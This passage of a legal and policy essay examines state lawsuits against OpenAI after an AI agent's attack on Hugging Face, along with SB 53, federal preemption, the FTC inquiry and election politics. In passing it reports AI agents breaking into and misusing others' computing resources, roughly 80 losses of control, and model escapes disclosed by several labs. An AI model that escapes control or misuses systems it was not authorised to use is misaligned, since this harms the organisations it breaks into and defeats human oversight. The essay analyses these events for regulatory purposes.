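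But one of California's allegations comes close to an SB 53 claim. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and the act penalises a large developer that does not follow its published framework. OpenAI has two relevant documents, however. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. If only the newer one is binding under SB 53, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may not violate the act. The promise could still be misleading under the UCL, which also lets a judge order changes to OpenAI's testing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty.

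Bonta could treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the UCL. That would make SB 53 more useful than one would expect from its small penalties.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover a future attack like the one on Hugging Face but less of what California is suing over, because an agent that misused someone else's computing power without reaching confidential data might not count. OpenAI published the request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time to pass it.

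AI statutes also attract constitutional challenges. Musk's xAI has sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to disclose trade secrets (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The case has reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending the law. In April xAI also sued over Colorado's AI act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). A company has little hope of getting a whole consumer protection statute struck down on constitutional grounds. OpenAI can object only to how a state applies one, so these older laws are a safer basis for a suit if the states seek modest orders.

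### The case for suing

Bonta mainly argues that developing a new technology does not put anyone "above the law", as Barmann quotes him. In a November 2025 letter, he and 35 other attorneys general told Congress that states must be able to use existing laws against the risks of AI and write new ones (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

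Suing under existing laws is faster than passing new ones. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it will take effect a year and a half later. Bonta sued less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Florida needed hardly any preliminary steps. Its Attorney General's Office states in the complaint that it can enforce FDUTPA and common law claims in the public interest, and that it had investigated and decided that suing would serve that interest.

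An investigation can also uncover facts that a company has not published. Bonta's office used one to obtain OpenAI's figure of about 80 losses of control, which had not come out under any provision of SB 53. The states' tobacco cases of the 1990s forced cigarette companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. Congress did not give a federal agency general authority over tobacco until 2009, so for more than a decade the main national restrictions on cigarette marketing came from a settlement with the states.

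A subpoena's effectiveness depends on the state's willingness to enforce it, though. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack while monitoring the rest of the industry. By November it was accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. Now that California has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to produce specific records and penalise it if it does not. The company can still dispute which records are relevant, and such disputes often last for months.

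The Hugging Face attack also gives Bonta a good example of why states need general laws. Legislators wrote SB 53 with catastrophic risk in mind and set its reporting thresholds too high to cover the attack. A nuisance statute can apply even to harms that nobody predicted.

### The case against

Legislators in California, New York and Texas all considered stricter AI rules and passed weaker ones. Texas is now asking a county judge to require outside approval of every new model offered to Texans, although its legislature required nothing of the kind. Florida and Arkansas want courts to restrict development itself.

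In 2000 Robert Reich, formerly President Clinton's labour secretary, criticised the government's suits against tobacco and gun companies as a way to bypass the democratic process. His objection applies much more to the demands for approval of new AI models than to the deception claims, because legislators banned false advertising long ago and a state that enforces the ban is carrying out their decision.

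Judges also lack technical staff. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit in which several states claimed that power companies' carbon emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that federal judges did not have the scientific, economic and technological resources of an agency. A San Francisco judge deciding whether a sandbox is strong enough will face the same problem.

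Ginsburg, however, could point to the Environmental Protection Agency, which Congress had assigned to regulate emissions. Congress has created no comparable regulator for frontier AI. A judge can hear experts from both sides, and units like New York's could help states ask better questions. But an expert who testifies for a week cannot follow a company's models as they change, so a court is much better at deciding what happened in July 2026 than at supervising OpenAI's testing in 2028.

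President Trump objected to conflicting state rules in an executive order of December 2025, complaining of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He was describing statutes, but separate court orders against one company can conflict too. Crowell & Moring, which advises companies, warns that the pace and breadth of the suits are making compliance more complex for developers, the businesses that use their products, and investors.

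Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Florida sued on 1 June, and by mid-September OpenAI had released three more versions of its flagship model, while the parties had only just finished arguing about which court should hear the case. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish information when they release a model. But OpenAI allegedly ignored part of that duty, and Bonta is not reported to have sought a penalty. An AI statute will not prevent much harm either if the attorney general does not enforce it.

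Critics of Paxton's suit can also point to his Senate race. Voters elect the attorney general in all four states, so some mixture of politics and enforcement is unavoidable. OpenAI complains that the states are targeting "just one company". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta said when he opened the investigation that he was also watching whether the wider industry obeyed California law, which partly answers the complaint. By early December, however, Bonta had not announced a similar suit against Anthropic or Meta, although both disclosed escapes by their own models within days of the Hugging Face attack.

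The objections are strongest against the orders on future models, and much weaker against penalties for false statements or demands that OpenAI tell the victims of a break-in what its agents did.

### Whether Washington could stop the suits

Some of the attorneys general would prefer a federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Arizona's Kris Mayes signed the appeal (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*) and sued OpenAI the following month. An attorney general can want federal rules and still oppose preemption, because Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further.

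Trump's executive order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The order is also aimed at AI laws, and Texas's main count relies on a 1973 ban on deceptive trade practices, which the task force would have to argue is an AI law.

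Congress could do much more. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, leading developers, including OpenAI, would face audits twice a year.

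House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

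A suspension of laws about AI *development* would not necessarily stop consumer protection cases, although the Tech Times headline suggests that the draft would. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the draft focuses on developers of frontier models and does not directly cover most companies that only use AI. OpenAI both develops its models and sells ChatGPT to the public, so a court would have to decide which activity each claim concerns.

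Two Supreme Court cases about cigarettes suggest how it might do so. In 1992 the Court held that a federal law barring certain state "requirements" about smoking and health could block lawsuits as well as statutes, because damages also regulate how a company behaves. It rejected some claims that cigarette advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but allowed claims that the companies had lied. In 2008 it let smokers sue under Maine's consumer protection statute over cigarettes described as "light", because the duty not to deceive applied to every business and was not a rule about smoking.

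By the same reasoning, Texas and Arizona could probably continue with their claims that OpenAI misled the public. Florida's request to halt new models would be at serious risk of failing, since it is almost entirely about development. In California's case, Bonta could still argue that OpenAI lied about monitoring its tests, but he might have to wait three years for an order telling the company how to run them.

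The final wording of a federal AI law would matter more than either precedent. In 2005 Congress protected gun manufacturers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss pending ones. An AI law could contain a similar clause or expressly preserve state consumer protection suits.

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June the White House was discussing a deal in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the administration's side would support legislation on children's online safety, according to *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (Tech Times, 2026). No bill text existed at that point.

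### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal counterpart to the states' consumer protection laws. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in late September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

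On 14 October, the day Arizona and seven other states sued, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was over 50 pages long, citing a person familiar with the inquiry. The FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to question top executives and to send demands to other AI organisations.

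The request covers what OpenAI told consumers and what its agents did during testing, which are the two halves of the states' cases. It is also less open than any of the state suits to OpenAI's objection about being singled out. Federal law allows the commission to share what it finds with the attorneys general under conditions of confidentiality, which could save them from repeating some of the work.

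But the FTC has weaker financial remedies. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, although it can seek penalties for breaking particular rules, such as those on children's data. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the commission could not recover money for consumers through its main route to federal court. Texas can ask for penalties from the start. The state suits would therefore be worth pursuing even if the FTC brought a strong case.

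The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. In October, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, that group announced that AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. That is a much faster response than a lawsuit. The penalty for ignoring the mandate is unclear, since Congress had not passed a general law on AI incidents.

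The administration is investigating AI companies while trying to limit what states can do to them. The attorneys general in Texas and Florida can at least say that federal officials share their concerns. OpenAI may reply that an active federal inquiry makes eleven state cases unnecessary, though an FTC investigation does not by itself suspend a state's suit.

### Parties, elections and the next attorneys general

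Nine of the eleven states that sued OpenAI had Republican attorneys general, and the other two, Arizona and California, had Democrats. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* contrasts the October group with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The number of states suing is a poor measure of Democratic interest because New York, which has a Democratic attorney general, leads the 42-state investigation of OpenAI and may sue later.

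The states' demands do not divide neatly by party either. Republican Florida and Texas have asked for some of the most drastic limits on new models, although the Republican president wants fewer state restrictions on AI. Democratic California's case focuses more than the others on how OpenAI tests its models. If Congress tried to stop the suits, attorneys general from both parties would have reason to object.

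All four states' attorney general offices were on the ballot on 3 November 2026. Texas was certain to get a new one because Paxton had run for the Senate, while Mayes, Uthmeier and Bonta had sought new terms. Bonta sued OpenAI thirteen days after the election, so the campaign cannot explain his timing.

The state is the plaintiff, so a case continues after a change of attorney general, but the new officeholder can settle, narrow or drop it. Paxton's successor could, for example, abandon the evaluator and concentrate on parental tools, where Texas has better evidence. The successor could also send OpenAI a notice under TRAIGA and add a claim if the company did not respond adequately, although intent would still be hard to prove.

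The antitrust case against Microsoft shows why having several governments sue can matter. In 2001, after a change of president, the Justice Department gave up its attempt to break up the company and soon settled. Nine states refused to join the settlement and kept asking for stricter terms. They won few of these, but Microsoft could not end the whole case by persuading one new administration. Similarly, OpenAI cannot end all the state suits against it by persuading one government.

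The elections may affect the suits more through Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Since House Democrats rejected the June draft so quickly, a three-year suspension in that form looks less likely than before the vote. Any new federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so he could demand some preemption in return for signing.
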